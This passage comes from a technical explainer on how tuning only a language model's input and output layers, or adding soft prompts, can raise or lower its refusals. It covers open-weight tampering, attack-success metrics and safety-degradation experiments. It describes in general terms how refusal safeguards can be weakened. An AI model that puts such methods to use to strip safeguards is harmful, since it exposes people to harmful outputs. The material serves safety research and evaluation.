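# How far a language model's behavior can shift when only its input and output layers are tuned

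## The two ends of a language model and the ways to tune them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are in three parts of the network. An embedding matrix at the input turns pieces of text into vectors, a stack of transformer blocks transforms those vectors, and an unembedding matrix at the output turns the result into scores. In a large model, the blocks hold most of the parameters. Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests. People who want to remove that behavior or make it more robust usually change the blocks, but they can also leave the blocks unchanged and tune only the two matrices. How far this can shift a model's refusals matters for protecting models whose parameters are public and for understanding where in the network refusals come from.

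### One sentence through the model

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with an ID number. For example, it might split "The kettle is on the" into five tokens, one for each word.

The embedding matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, write its shape as V × d, where V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the width of the model. The model first uses each token's ID to look up its row, and the d numbers in that row are the token's input vector. Context plays no part at this step, so "kettle" gets the same vector whatever text surrounds it.

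The vectors from the lookup then pass through the blocks. In the notation of *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), the lookup gives h⁽⁰⁾ = E(x), and each block F⁽ⁱ⁾ computes h⁽ⁱ⁾ = F⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾). Every block contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. The vector for a position at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last block, the hidden state at the final "the" carries information not only about that word but also about kettles and the grammar, which now calls for a noun.

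The unembedding matrix also has one row per token. The raw score, or logit, of token i is the inner product ⟨h, uᵢ⟩ of the final hidden state h and that token's row uᵢ (see *Representational Capacity*, 2026, a study of the geometry of these vectors). For example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions instead of thousands, h is (2, 1), the row for "stove" is (1, 0.5) and the row for "moon" is (−1, 1). The logits are then 2.5 and −1. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary, so "stove" is about 33 times as probable as "moon". The software samples a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text. The new token then goes through the embedding matrix, and the process repeats.

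The two ends are unequal because a change at the input passes through every block, while a change at the output can reach the blocks only through the token that the software picks and the loop feeds back.

### One matrix or two

The two matrices hold the same number of values, and some models use a single matrix for both. Press and Wolf introduced these tied embeddings in 2017 for an older type of network, and early transformers such as GPT-2 adopted them. Tying saves a large share of the parameters in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a small research model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models mostly use separate matrices. The Qwen3 family, for example, ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2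 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied.

Input and output matrices that are trained separately end up quite different. In an untied version of the model OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, which means the vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. Fitting the best linear map between the two spaces raised the similarity only to 0.574. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) concludes that one direction in hidden-state space can correspond to different tokens, depending on which matrix is used to interpret it.

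In a tied model, the shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. After a linear fit, the tied OLMo matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues trace this to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger. Tuning only one end of a tied model requires first copying the matrix so that each end has its own. Otherwise, an edit meant for the input also changes the same tokens' scores at the output, so a result from a tied model may not carry over to an untied one.

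### Base models, aligned models and refusal

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests produces an aligned model. The model card of Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* covers both kinds. Meta trained the aligned version for helpfulness and safety, using supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

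Refusal means declining a request, usually with a recognizable opening such as "I cannot". Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Base models are inconsistent about refusing. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) read ten replies to harmful requests from each of several models in *TamperBench*, a test suite for how well safeguards survive modification. The smallest Llama base model refused none of the ten requests; it continued writing the request nine times and produced incoherent text once. The base version of Qwen3-4B refused four. Ten replies per model is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that the line between base and aligned models is less clear than the definitions imply.

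Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and change them. Meta's license explicitly permits modifications. An acceptable-use policy forbids harmful uses, but it is only a legal barrier once someone has downloaded the files. Hossain and colleagues use the word "tampering" for modifications to a model's weights or internal vectors, a definition that covers every technique below.

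### Three ways to tune the ends

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed among the input embeddings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gave prompt tuning its standard form. The embedding lookup turns a text of n tokens into n vectors. Prompt tuning puts p more vectors in front of them, and the frozen model processes all p + n. Training adjusts only the p added vectors, or p × d numbers if each vector has length d. These vectors can lie anywhere in the embedding space, whereas an ordinary prompt can use only the rows of the embedding matrix. Lester and colleagues found most of the vectors they trained hard to interpret.

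Embedding-only tuning changes the embedding matrix from E to E + ΔE and freezes everything else. ΔE may be nonzero in every row or only a few. This adds nothing to the input and only changes the vectors that represent its tokens. Unembedding-only tuning changes the output matrix from U to U + ΔU, by training or by direct edit. The logit of token i becomes ⟨h, uᵢ + Δuᵢ⟩, while the hidden states for any given text stay the same. Usage varies in the literature, and Zhong and Andreas use "embedding-only training" to mean tuning both ends at once.

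Soft prompts are closely related to embedding-only tuning. Lester and colleagues note that a soft prompt is equivalent to a fixed prompt of special tokens whose embeddings alone can change. A 20-token soft prompt would have the same effect as adding 20 rows to the embedding matrix, training only those rows, and starting every input with the corresponding tokens. However, someone must add the soft prompt to each input, whereas an edited embedding matrix needs no further action.

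An edited row of the embedding matrix has an effect only where its token occurs, in the prompt or in the reply so far, whereas an edited row of the unembedding matrix affects every step of every reply. This is because the model scores every token at every step, and the softmax makes each token's probability depend on all the scores.

Several related techniques are easy to confuse with these. One is to change the vectors of a single prompt after the lookup, for one run, without changing the embedding matrix. The "embedding attack" in TamperBench is a run-time method that doesn't change the weights, so despite its name it doesn't test embedding-only tuning. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang proposed in 2021, supplies trained vectors at every layer, not just at the input. Low-rank adapters add the product of two thin matrices to weight matrices, usually inside the blocks. Activation steering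 adds a vector to the hidden state partway through the stack while the model runs.

| Method | What someone stores | Does the change persist? | Which inputs it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | A few vectors, separate from the model | Only while someone keeps inserting them | Those that carry the vectors |
| Embedding-only tuning | A new embedding matrix, or its changed rows | Yes, in the weights | Those where a changed token occurs in prompt or reply |
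| Unembedding-only tuning | A new unembedding matrix, or its changed rows | Yes, in the weights | All, at every generated token |
| Temporary change to a prompt's embeddings | Nothing, or one prompt's altered vectors | No | One prompt |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors for every layer | Only while someone keeps inserting them | Those that carry the vectors |
| Low-rank adapter | Two thin matrices per adapted weight matrix | While attached, or for good after merging | All |
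| Activation steering | One or more vectors, and code to add them | Only while the code runs | All, or those the operator selects |

### How large the ends are

In Llama 3.1 8B, the input and output matrices each hold about 6.5% of the parameters, or about 13% together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the model 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary rounded to 128,000. The configuration file of a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the exact vocabulary size, 128,256, and marks the embeddings as untied, meaning the two matrices are separate. Each therefore holds 128,256 × 4,096 = 525,336,576 parameters, out of a total that NVIDIA puts at 8.03 billion. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model, and a single edited row has 4,096.

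These figures do not rank the methods by power. With the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, Lester and colleagues matched the results of tuning the entire model on a set of language-understanding tasks, using soft prompts with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. At that size even a one-vector prompt did well, while most smaller models needed a longer one. The tasks were benign and the frozen model presumably had most of the skill already, so the results are no guide to safety behavior. They do show that a small change can have a large effect if it enters at the input, where every later layer processes it. Size is also a poor measure of power for the input and output matrices, which have the same number of parameters but differ in what they can compute.

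### Measuring refusal

Most experiments on refusal report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. This rate depends on what counts as an answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output, and found only five that had developed their own definition of harm. Many of the others borrowed one from earlier work or relied on the grading model's judgment.

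Keyword matching takes the least computation. A program searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as compliance. Wan and colleagues give the example of a request for fake news, to which a model replies with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a successful attack. Gibberish also counts as a success, as does a base model's reply that merely continues the request. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), people rated 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1, and keyword matching scored the replies 0.48 higher on average. The method is close to circular for work on the output end, because a change to the unembedding matrix can lower the scores of the same words the program searches for. If the model then declines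 in other words or drifts off the subject, the program records a success.

Trained classifiers and model judges, which are language models instructed to grade a reply, do better overall, but their accuracy varies. On the same replies, one widely used GPT-4 judge overshot by 0.21, while the classifier from the HarmBench test suite was off by only 0.01. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators over 1,040 identical replies, 48 of which their single human annotator had counted as harmful. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best evaluator, a judge with written criteria, reached 0.81, and OpenAI's moderation tool reached 0.21. The moderation tool scores the reply without the request. For one model, it flagged 34 replies that the annotator did not count as harmful. Keyword matching classed 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The cutoff also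 affects the measured success rate. With a judge that grades from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT score to deal with empty answers. A judge model marks whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

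(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does incoherent text with the lowest rating on both scales. A very detailed but completely unconvincing reply scores 0.5. The average bias across the human-rated replies was about 0.01.

A low score under this formula can mean a firm refusal or a broken model. Hossain and colleagues found that the smallest models they tested scored lower after tampering mainly because their answers were poorer, while refusal rates were about the same. High scores can also mislead. When they picked whichever modification of Qwen3-8B gave the highest StrongREJECT score, with no limit on side effects, the model's accuracy on the reasoning test MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model scores as dangerous but may be of little use to anyone. Their main results therefore include only modifications that reduce accuracy by at most a tenth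 of its original value, and experiments that tune only the input and output layers need a similar check.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a worse result. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 replies that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and judged 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. The harmless replies included indirect refusals, the paper's term for replies that appear to engage but redirect or withhold what the user asked for.

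This conflicts less than it seems to with the good agreement that Souly and colleagues found, because the labelers saw only flagged replies, and one of the attacks involved up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a judge catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It classifies about 95% of the replies correctly, yet 49 of its 69 flags are false. False alarms will make up most of the flags wherever real successes are rare, or where an experimenter tries many variants and keeps the one with the best score. These effects may not fully explain the disagreement, since four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, though that sample also came from the flagged ones.

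Large effects are more reliable than small ones because scores vary with the evaluator. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators ranked an attack that removes refusal from a model's hidden states far above one that adds text to the prompt, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two ways of tuning a model could easily come from the evaluator.

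## What changes at the ends can and cannot compute

Let E be the embedding matrix, F the frozen stack of blocks, and U the unembedding matrix, so that the model computes U·F(E(x)) on input x. Editing the embedding matrix changes this to U·F((E + ΔE)(x)), and F can then return a completely different hidden state. Editing the unembedding matrix gives (U + ΔU)·F(E(x)), which leaves the hidden state F(E(x)) unchanged. Two prompts that lead to the same final hidden state therefore get the same next-token probabilities under any unembedding matrix, though an input edit may still give them different ones.

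An output edit can still have a large indirect effect through the tokens the model picks. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a reply as a product with one factor per token, each conditional on the prompt and the reply so far. An edit that changes the first token therefore changes the text that every later factor depends on. If an edit raises the probability of one opening word from 1% to 99% and changes nothing else, every reply that begins with that word becomes 99 times as probable. However, unlike a soft prompt, the edit can only give the transformer blocks ordinary tokens as input.

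Yu and colleagues proved their theorems for hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. They showed that a hard prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss (negative log-probability) per token. In a 1,000-token reply, the 99-fold change above moves this average by less than 0.005, so the theorem is compatible with a few opening words deciding between refusal and compliance.

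### A toy output layer

Suppose the final hidden state has three numbers, (harm, request, 1). The first is 1 if the text is about something harmful, the second is 1 if it asks for help, and the constant lets a row raise or lower its score everywhere. There are two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The answer token's row is (0, 0, 0), so its score is always 0. The refusal token's row starts as (0, 0, −1), so its score is always −1, and a model that picks the higher score never refuses. Changing only the refusal row to (2, 2, −3) gives these scores:

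| Text | Hidden state | Refusal score before | Refusal score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the weather | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| A request for a soup recipe | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| A news report about a poisoning | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| A request for help with a poisoning | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

When the software picks the top score, the model now refuses only harmful requests. When it samples instead, the model refuses the harmful request 73% of the time and the soup recipe request 27% of the time. Multiplying the new row by five changes these figures to over 99% and under 1%. One row is enough because the blocks already compute whether the input is harmful and whether it is a request.

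Some patterns are impossible with two rows. Suppose the model should refuse on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and comply on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtract the answer row from the refusal row and call the result (α, β, γ). The model refuses when α·harm + β·request + γ is above zero, so the pattern requires

- γ > 0 and α + β + γ > 0, to refuse on (0, 0) and (1, 1)
- α + γ < 0 and β + γ < 0, to comply on (1, 0) and (0, 1)

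Adding the two inequalities for refusal gives α + β + 2γ > 0, and adding the two for compliance gives α + β + 2γ < 0. These cannot both hold, so no pair of rows produces this pattern.

Real models can open a refusal in several ways, which removes the limit. For example, "Sorry" can have the row (−2, −2, 1) and "I" the row (2, 2, −3), with the answer row left at zero. "Sorry" then scores 1 on (0, 0), "I" scores 1 on (1, 1), and both score −1 on the two mixed cases. The model therefore refuses on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and answers the mixed cases, which it could not do with one refusal token. The boundary between refusing and complying is now piecewise linear, and each further opener can add another piece. However, words such as "I" also begin harmless answers, so editing their rows has side effects.

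A wider hidden state also lets the output layer fit more prompts. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a single pair of output-layer rows can fit any pattern of refusals on up to 4,096 prompts, as long as the prompts' hidden states are linearly independent. Such a fit may not extend to new prompts. To generalize, it needs the final hidden state to represent the relevant distinction consistently, and only the blocks can compute that representation.

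### What a soft prompt does to attention

Soft prompts affect the rest of the text through attention. In an attention step, each position assigns weights to the positions it can see and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them. The weights sum to 1, so the prompt's vectors take weight away from the text. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, split the result for a token x₀ into two parts. For one attention head, the formula amounts to

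Att(x₀, [P, X]) = λ·Att(x₀, X) + (1 − λ)·Att(x₀, P),

where P is the prompt, X is the text and λ is the share of attention left for the text. For example, suppose the text alone would contribute (2, 0), the prompt's vector is (0, 4), and the prompt takes three quarters of the attention. The result is (0.5, 3).

In the first layer, the prompt can shrink the text's contribution and add a vector of its own, but it cannot change the relative attention weights within the text. If x₀ gave "kettle" twice the weight of "stove" without the prompt, it still does with the prompt. The relative weights can change in the next layer, because its input is the altered vectors from the first. Editing the embedding matrix can change the relative weights even in the first layer, because it changes the text's own vectors.

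Wang and colleagues constructed a dataset of just two examples, [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], that a one-layer network cannot fit with a prompt of any length. Both examples end in x₀, so the prompt adds a vector in the same direction to both. Each correct answer requires that direction to lie in a particular cone, and they chose the examples so that the two cones do not overlap. In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point. Tuning either the feed-forward step or a small low-rank adapter brought the error almost to zero.

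The proof assumes a single attention head and full-rank matrices, which real models lack. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) dropped most of these assumptions in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* and still found that prompts can reach only a small part of a single layer's possible outputs.

The known limit for deeper networks is weaker. Wang and colleagues proved that if every attention and feed-forward step shrinks the distances between its inputs, the network is invertible, and no prompt can make two different inputs produce the same output. This does not rule out a prompt that makes a model refuse everything. To answer many requests with the same "I cannot", the model only has to give the same token the top score each time, and different output vectors can do this.

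Experiments also suggest that trained vectors are less effective at the input than inside the network. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they added the vectors only at the input instead of at every layer. They ranked ordinary text prompts as weaker still.

*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favorable result, showing that a trained prompt can pick out the relevant tokens in a text and ignore the noise. The prompt vector attends to the text, and a newly trained output head takes the result as input, so this setup trains something at both ends. Chat models process text from left to right, so a soft prompt at the front cannot attend to the request that follows. The mechanism would need vectors placed after the request.

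### Networks built to be prompted

Several theorems seem to suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues also proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class if given the right soft prompt. The class contains all sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as the input.

The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and numbers them. The prompt is the number of the desired function, and the network works as a lookup table. If inputs and outputs are single values rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ possible functions, and the network has to contain all ten billion before anyone writes a prompt.

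*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a similar result for computation in general. It shows that one particular finite transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, so the transformer in effect interprets the prompt as a program. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), reports a related theorem for trained prefixes, in which a single attention head is enough but the number of layers must grow in proportion to sequence length.

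These theorems show that some network can do anything when prompted, but the network's weights are chosen for the proof, so we can infer little about a given pretrained model. Training on text does not turn a model into a lookup table of all functions, and a prompt that names an entry is no use to a model without the table. The constructions can also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues applied one from 2025 to a network as wide as BERT-base, an older language model, and calculated that memorizing two pairs of two-token sequences would require a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ neurons.

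*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any reasonably smooth function of one query token. The proof uses the resemblance between attention and a classical method of estimating a function from samples. That method estimates the value at a new point by averaging the known values, with more weight on nearby samples. Each prompt vector stores one sample. It carries the known value, and its direction determines how strongly a query attends to it. The vector is found by solving a few linear equations, which almost always have a solution when the weights are random.

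The prompt therefore contains the function as individual samples, so it has to be long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks as n^(−2α/(2α + D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors, α measures smoothness and is at most 1, and D is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. With α = 1 and D = 10, halving the squared error takes a prompt 64 times as long. The vectors also have to get larger as the prompt gets longer.

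This result is compatible with the two-example dataset that no prompt can fit. That dataset requires inputs with different earlier tokens and the same last token, whereas Hsu and Lai's input has only one token besides the prompt. Their theorem does not cover refusal, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on how its words combine, but it weakens the objection that prompts are powerful only in networks designed for them.

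### How much a prompt can hold

Meyer and colleagues asked how much new information a prompt can give an arbitrary transformer, whatever its weights. Their proof is a counting argument. Nearby prompts produce nearby outputs, so a prompt of p vectors has only a limited number of distinguishably different effects. If someone wants the model to produce k particular outputs of m tokens each, the number of possible lists of outputs grows with m × k. Beyond a certain point there are far more lists than effects. The share of lists that some prompt can achieve is at most

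[(3Lr/ε)^p / (r/3ε)^(mk)]^d,

where d is the width, r is the largest allowed vector length, ε is the tolerated error, and L is how many times the network can magnify a difference between inputs.

The bound starts to apply when m × k exceeds p × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε), so capacity grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. If r is 30 times ε and each of 32 layers can magnify differences tenfold (so L is 10³²), a 20-vector prompt can fix at most about 680 output vectors, or 68 arbitrary ten-token outputs. A real prompt may fix far fewer.

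They also prove that capacity has a ceiling no matter how long the prompt is, and present this as an explanation for why models get worse with long contexts. The ceiling looks too high to explain that. The threshold in their theorem is at least about (2Lr)^d input-output pairs, where d is the model's width. Even if 2Lr were only 2, a width of 768 would put the threshold above 10²³⁰ pairs.

Neither bound is much of an obstacle to changing how often a model refuses. The theorems concern arbitrary outputs that the prompt has to specify in full. If a model can already both refuse and answer, the prompt only has to carry enough information to select one or the other.

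### Prompting as a choice among learned behaviors

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer a theory of that choice. They treat pretraining as practice on many different tasks, where the model has to infer from the text so far which task it is facing. The best possible predictor then averages over the tasks:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, task) × P(task | text).

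A prompt is additional evidence about the task. It changes the last term and leaves the predictions for each task alone.

Their experiments use coin flips, for which the ideal predictor is known. If every bias was equally common in training, the ideal probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the model needs to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails gives exactly 1/5, but a single head afterward raises the prediction to 1/3. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails gives 20.6%, and another head raises it only to 21.4%. A good prompt therefore has to keep the prediction close to 20% as more flips arrive, as well as start it there.

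In this account, prompts fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. For example, suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random, that land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After one head, the ideal predicted chance of another is 68%, and it never rises above 80%. The unprompted predictor is close after one head, at 67%, but reaches 92% after ten heads in a row. A prompt of two heads and two tails brings that down to 81% but also lowers the prediction after one head to 57%. No prompt made of flips gets both predictions right, because flips can only concentrate the model's belief around a single bias and the target has two.

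Prompts also fail when the target task differs substantially from everything in pretraining. As support, Genewein and colleagues cite *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), which found that prefixes can "elicit skills present in the pretrained model" but cannot teach new ones.

The theory covers only prompts of ordinary tokens, so Genewein and colleagues also tested soft prompts on a small transformer with one attention layer. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors matched the ideal predictor, which even the best six-flip prompt could not do. For the pair of coins, no kind of prompt matched the ideal predictor, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights or using a low-rank adapter did match it. Tuning the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix, or both did not, although two of these three methods succeeded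 in an LSTM, an older recurrent type of network. The experiment directly compares soft prompts with tuning at either end, but its vocabulary had only two tokens, so it may not predict much about language models.

A soft prompt made even an untrained transformer predict the pair of coins quite well, although the effect faded quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The Bayesian account does not explain this effect, because the network had no learned tasks to choose from. Soft prompts can evidently exploit the network's machinery in ways that ordinary text cannot.

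### Random transformers with trained ends

Zhong and Andreas studied untrained networks in more depth. They set the blocks of small transformers to random values, froze them, and trained only the input and output layers. The main experiments used two blocks with a width of 1,024 and four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a requested marker.
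- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers digit by digit.
- **Parentheses:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The random networks solved all four tasks perfectly when both ends were trained, while a fully trained LSTM scored only 53% on decimal addition. Width was essential. At a width of 16, random networks scored 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on the needle task. Training only one end gave much more uneven results. The last column shows a network that uses a plain running sum instead of attention.

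| Task | Both ends | Input only | Output only | No real attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, new pairs | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | Not tested |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 97.3% |

Output-only training did not reach near-perfect accuracy on any task. Its scores were close to those of the network without real attention, which suggests that it made almost no use of the random attention layers. Input-only training solved three tasks. On modular addition, it reached 68% accuracy on the training pairs but failed on new ones, so it had memorized answers without learning the rule.

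The needle task shows how a trained input layer can make use of frozen attention. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker. In the second, the requested marker attended to its value. Fully trained models develop the same two-step pattern. Here the attention weights stayed at their random initial values, and training found token vectors that produced the pattern with those weights.

The trained ends confine the hidden states to a few directions in which the random blocks already compute something useful, which Zhong and Andreas call subspace selection. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation among the random network's input vectors, compared with 42% in a fully trained network. On the needle task, however, the random network was the less concentrated of the two. Zhong and Andreas also trained the ends of random networks to imitate other small transformers.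 The error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32, even when the imitating network was 512 wide. Tuning the ends seems to work best when the computation needs few dimensions.

Training only the input and output layers of a random network is an inefficient way to store facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained networks to memorize the list. A fully trained network learned 80.5% of it, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter. A random network with trained input and output layers learned 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trainable parameters did roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random network wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense, and adding more random layers did not help.

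### What carries over to chat models

The result most likely to carry over to trained models is that new input vectors can redirect unchanged attention layers. If this works with random blocks, it should also work with trained ones, which contain far more useful computation. The success rates are less likely to carry over. Zhong and Andreas could give each token whatever vector suited a single task, but someone tuning a chat model usually wants to preserve its command of language, which depends on the existing vectors. Their input layer also included a trainable position table. When they froze it and trained the rest of both ends, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%. Llama 3 has no such table because it handles positions inside the attention step.

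The failure of output-only training with random blocks may not carry over to a model trained to refuse. Nothing trains random blocks to represent harm or requests in their final hidden state, so the output layer has no relevant information to use. A model trained to refuse must already distinguish many of the requests it refuses from those it answers. In the toy example, changing one row was enough once that distinction was available.

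A similar gap between random and trained networks appears with prompts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2 contains. When random weights replaced GPT-2's pretrained ones, the method did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The good results on random networks came from coin flips and smooth functions. Tasks that involve real language probably depend much more on what the blocks learned in pretraining.

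The Bayesian account suggests that a soft prompt should be able to make a model refuse more or less often overall. Pretraining text contains both people who decline requests and people who fulfill them, and safety training strengthens the first behavior without necessarily erasing the second. It should be much harder to install a rule based on a distinction the model has never learned, such as refusing chemistry questions only when two particular conditions both hold. The account is only a rough guide here, because safety training rewards certain replies and does not simply teach the model to predict text. Genewein and colleagues also caution that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for the largest models.

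## Soft prompts and safety behavior

Experiments confirm that a soft prompt can make a chat model refuse more often or less often. Most of these experiments use prompt tuning, which researchers developed to adapt models to harmless tasks.

### Prompt tuning as an ordinary method

Prompt tuning trains its added vectors on examples, each with an input and a desired output. The software runs the model and measures the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the desired output. It then works backward through the frozen blocks to find how each number in the added vectors affects the loss, and adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce it. After thousands of these steps, the developer only has to store the trained vectors.

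In 2021, soft prompts appealed mainly because they required fewer resources than full tuning. Full tuning produces another copy of the whole model for every task, whereas one frozen model can handle requests for many tasks in the same batch, each with its own soft prompt. Lester and colleagues tested five sizes of T5 and found that the performance of soft prompts approached that of full tuning as the models grew, and matched it at the largest size. Initializing the prompt vectors with the embeddings of real words worked much better than using random values in small models, but made no difference in the largest.

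One experiment by Lester and colleagues resembles the problem of overriding a refusal. T5 had been pretrained to begin every output with a special marker, and they suspected that a prompt alone would have trouble overriding this tendency because the model's weights stay fixed. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid answer and scored 0%, but the largest model did well. Refusal is also partly a learned way of beginning a reply, so larger models' refusals may be easier to change with a prompt, though an older model's output markers are weak evidence for that.

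*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) adapted Llama 3 8B Instruct to 27 datasets with seven methods. Prompt tuning averaged 50.0 out of 100, while LoRA, the standard low-rank adapter, averaged 80.1. The untuned model averaged about 57, so prompt tuning made the model worse overall. In some cases, the prompt-tuned model gave the same answer to every question.

The training settings may explain much of this. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for every method, whereas Lester and colleagues used 0.3 with a different optimizer. On several datasets the prompt-tuned model scored almost the same as the untuned one, so the vectors may have hardly changed during training. Belanec and colleagues think that better results would probably require adjusting the settings for each dataset. Their comparison therefore shows that prompt tuning is hard to use without such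 adjustment, but is less informative about what a well-trained prompt can do.

Few people use prompt tuning. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined the configuration files of 49,982 lightly tuned models on Hugging Face and found that 640 used prompt tuning and 48,007 used LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists prompt tuning as a niche method.

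Taraghi and colleagues also tested whether tuning on harmless data affects safety. They trained four chat models on ordinary conversations using two small adapters, LoRA and IA3, and two soft-prompt methods, prompt tuning and P-tuning. P-tuning generates the soft prompt with a small extra network. They gave 235 tuned versions 330 harmful requests and had a classifier judge the replies. The average safety score fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. However, the soft-prompt methods tended to reduce safety, while the adapters tended to preserve or improve it. P-tuning had the most variable effects, with the largest drops in Mistral 7B, whose developers released it without specific safety training. Llama 3 8B changed little under any method.

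These results suggest that tuning only a few input vectors doesn't necessarily preserve safety behavior better than tuning parts of the blocks, but they don't show why. A soft prompt trained on friendly conversation might make a model more compliant in general, or it might put the model in an unfamiliar context where its safety training applies less reliably.

### How a safety prompt moves hidden states

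Many developers begin each conversation with a safety prompt, a written instruction to avoid harmful answers. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked whether these prompts work by helping a model recognize harmful requests or by making it more likely to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful.

To separate these explanations, they wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb. One pair covered how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They gave the questions to eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, with and without safety prompts. For each question, they recorded the final hidden state at the last input token, the vector that the unembedding matrix converts into scores for the first token of the reply. They then reduced these vectors to the two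 dimensions with the most variation.

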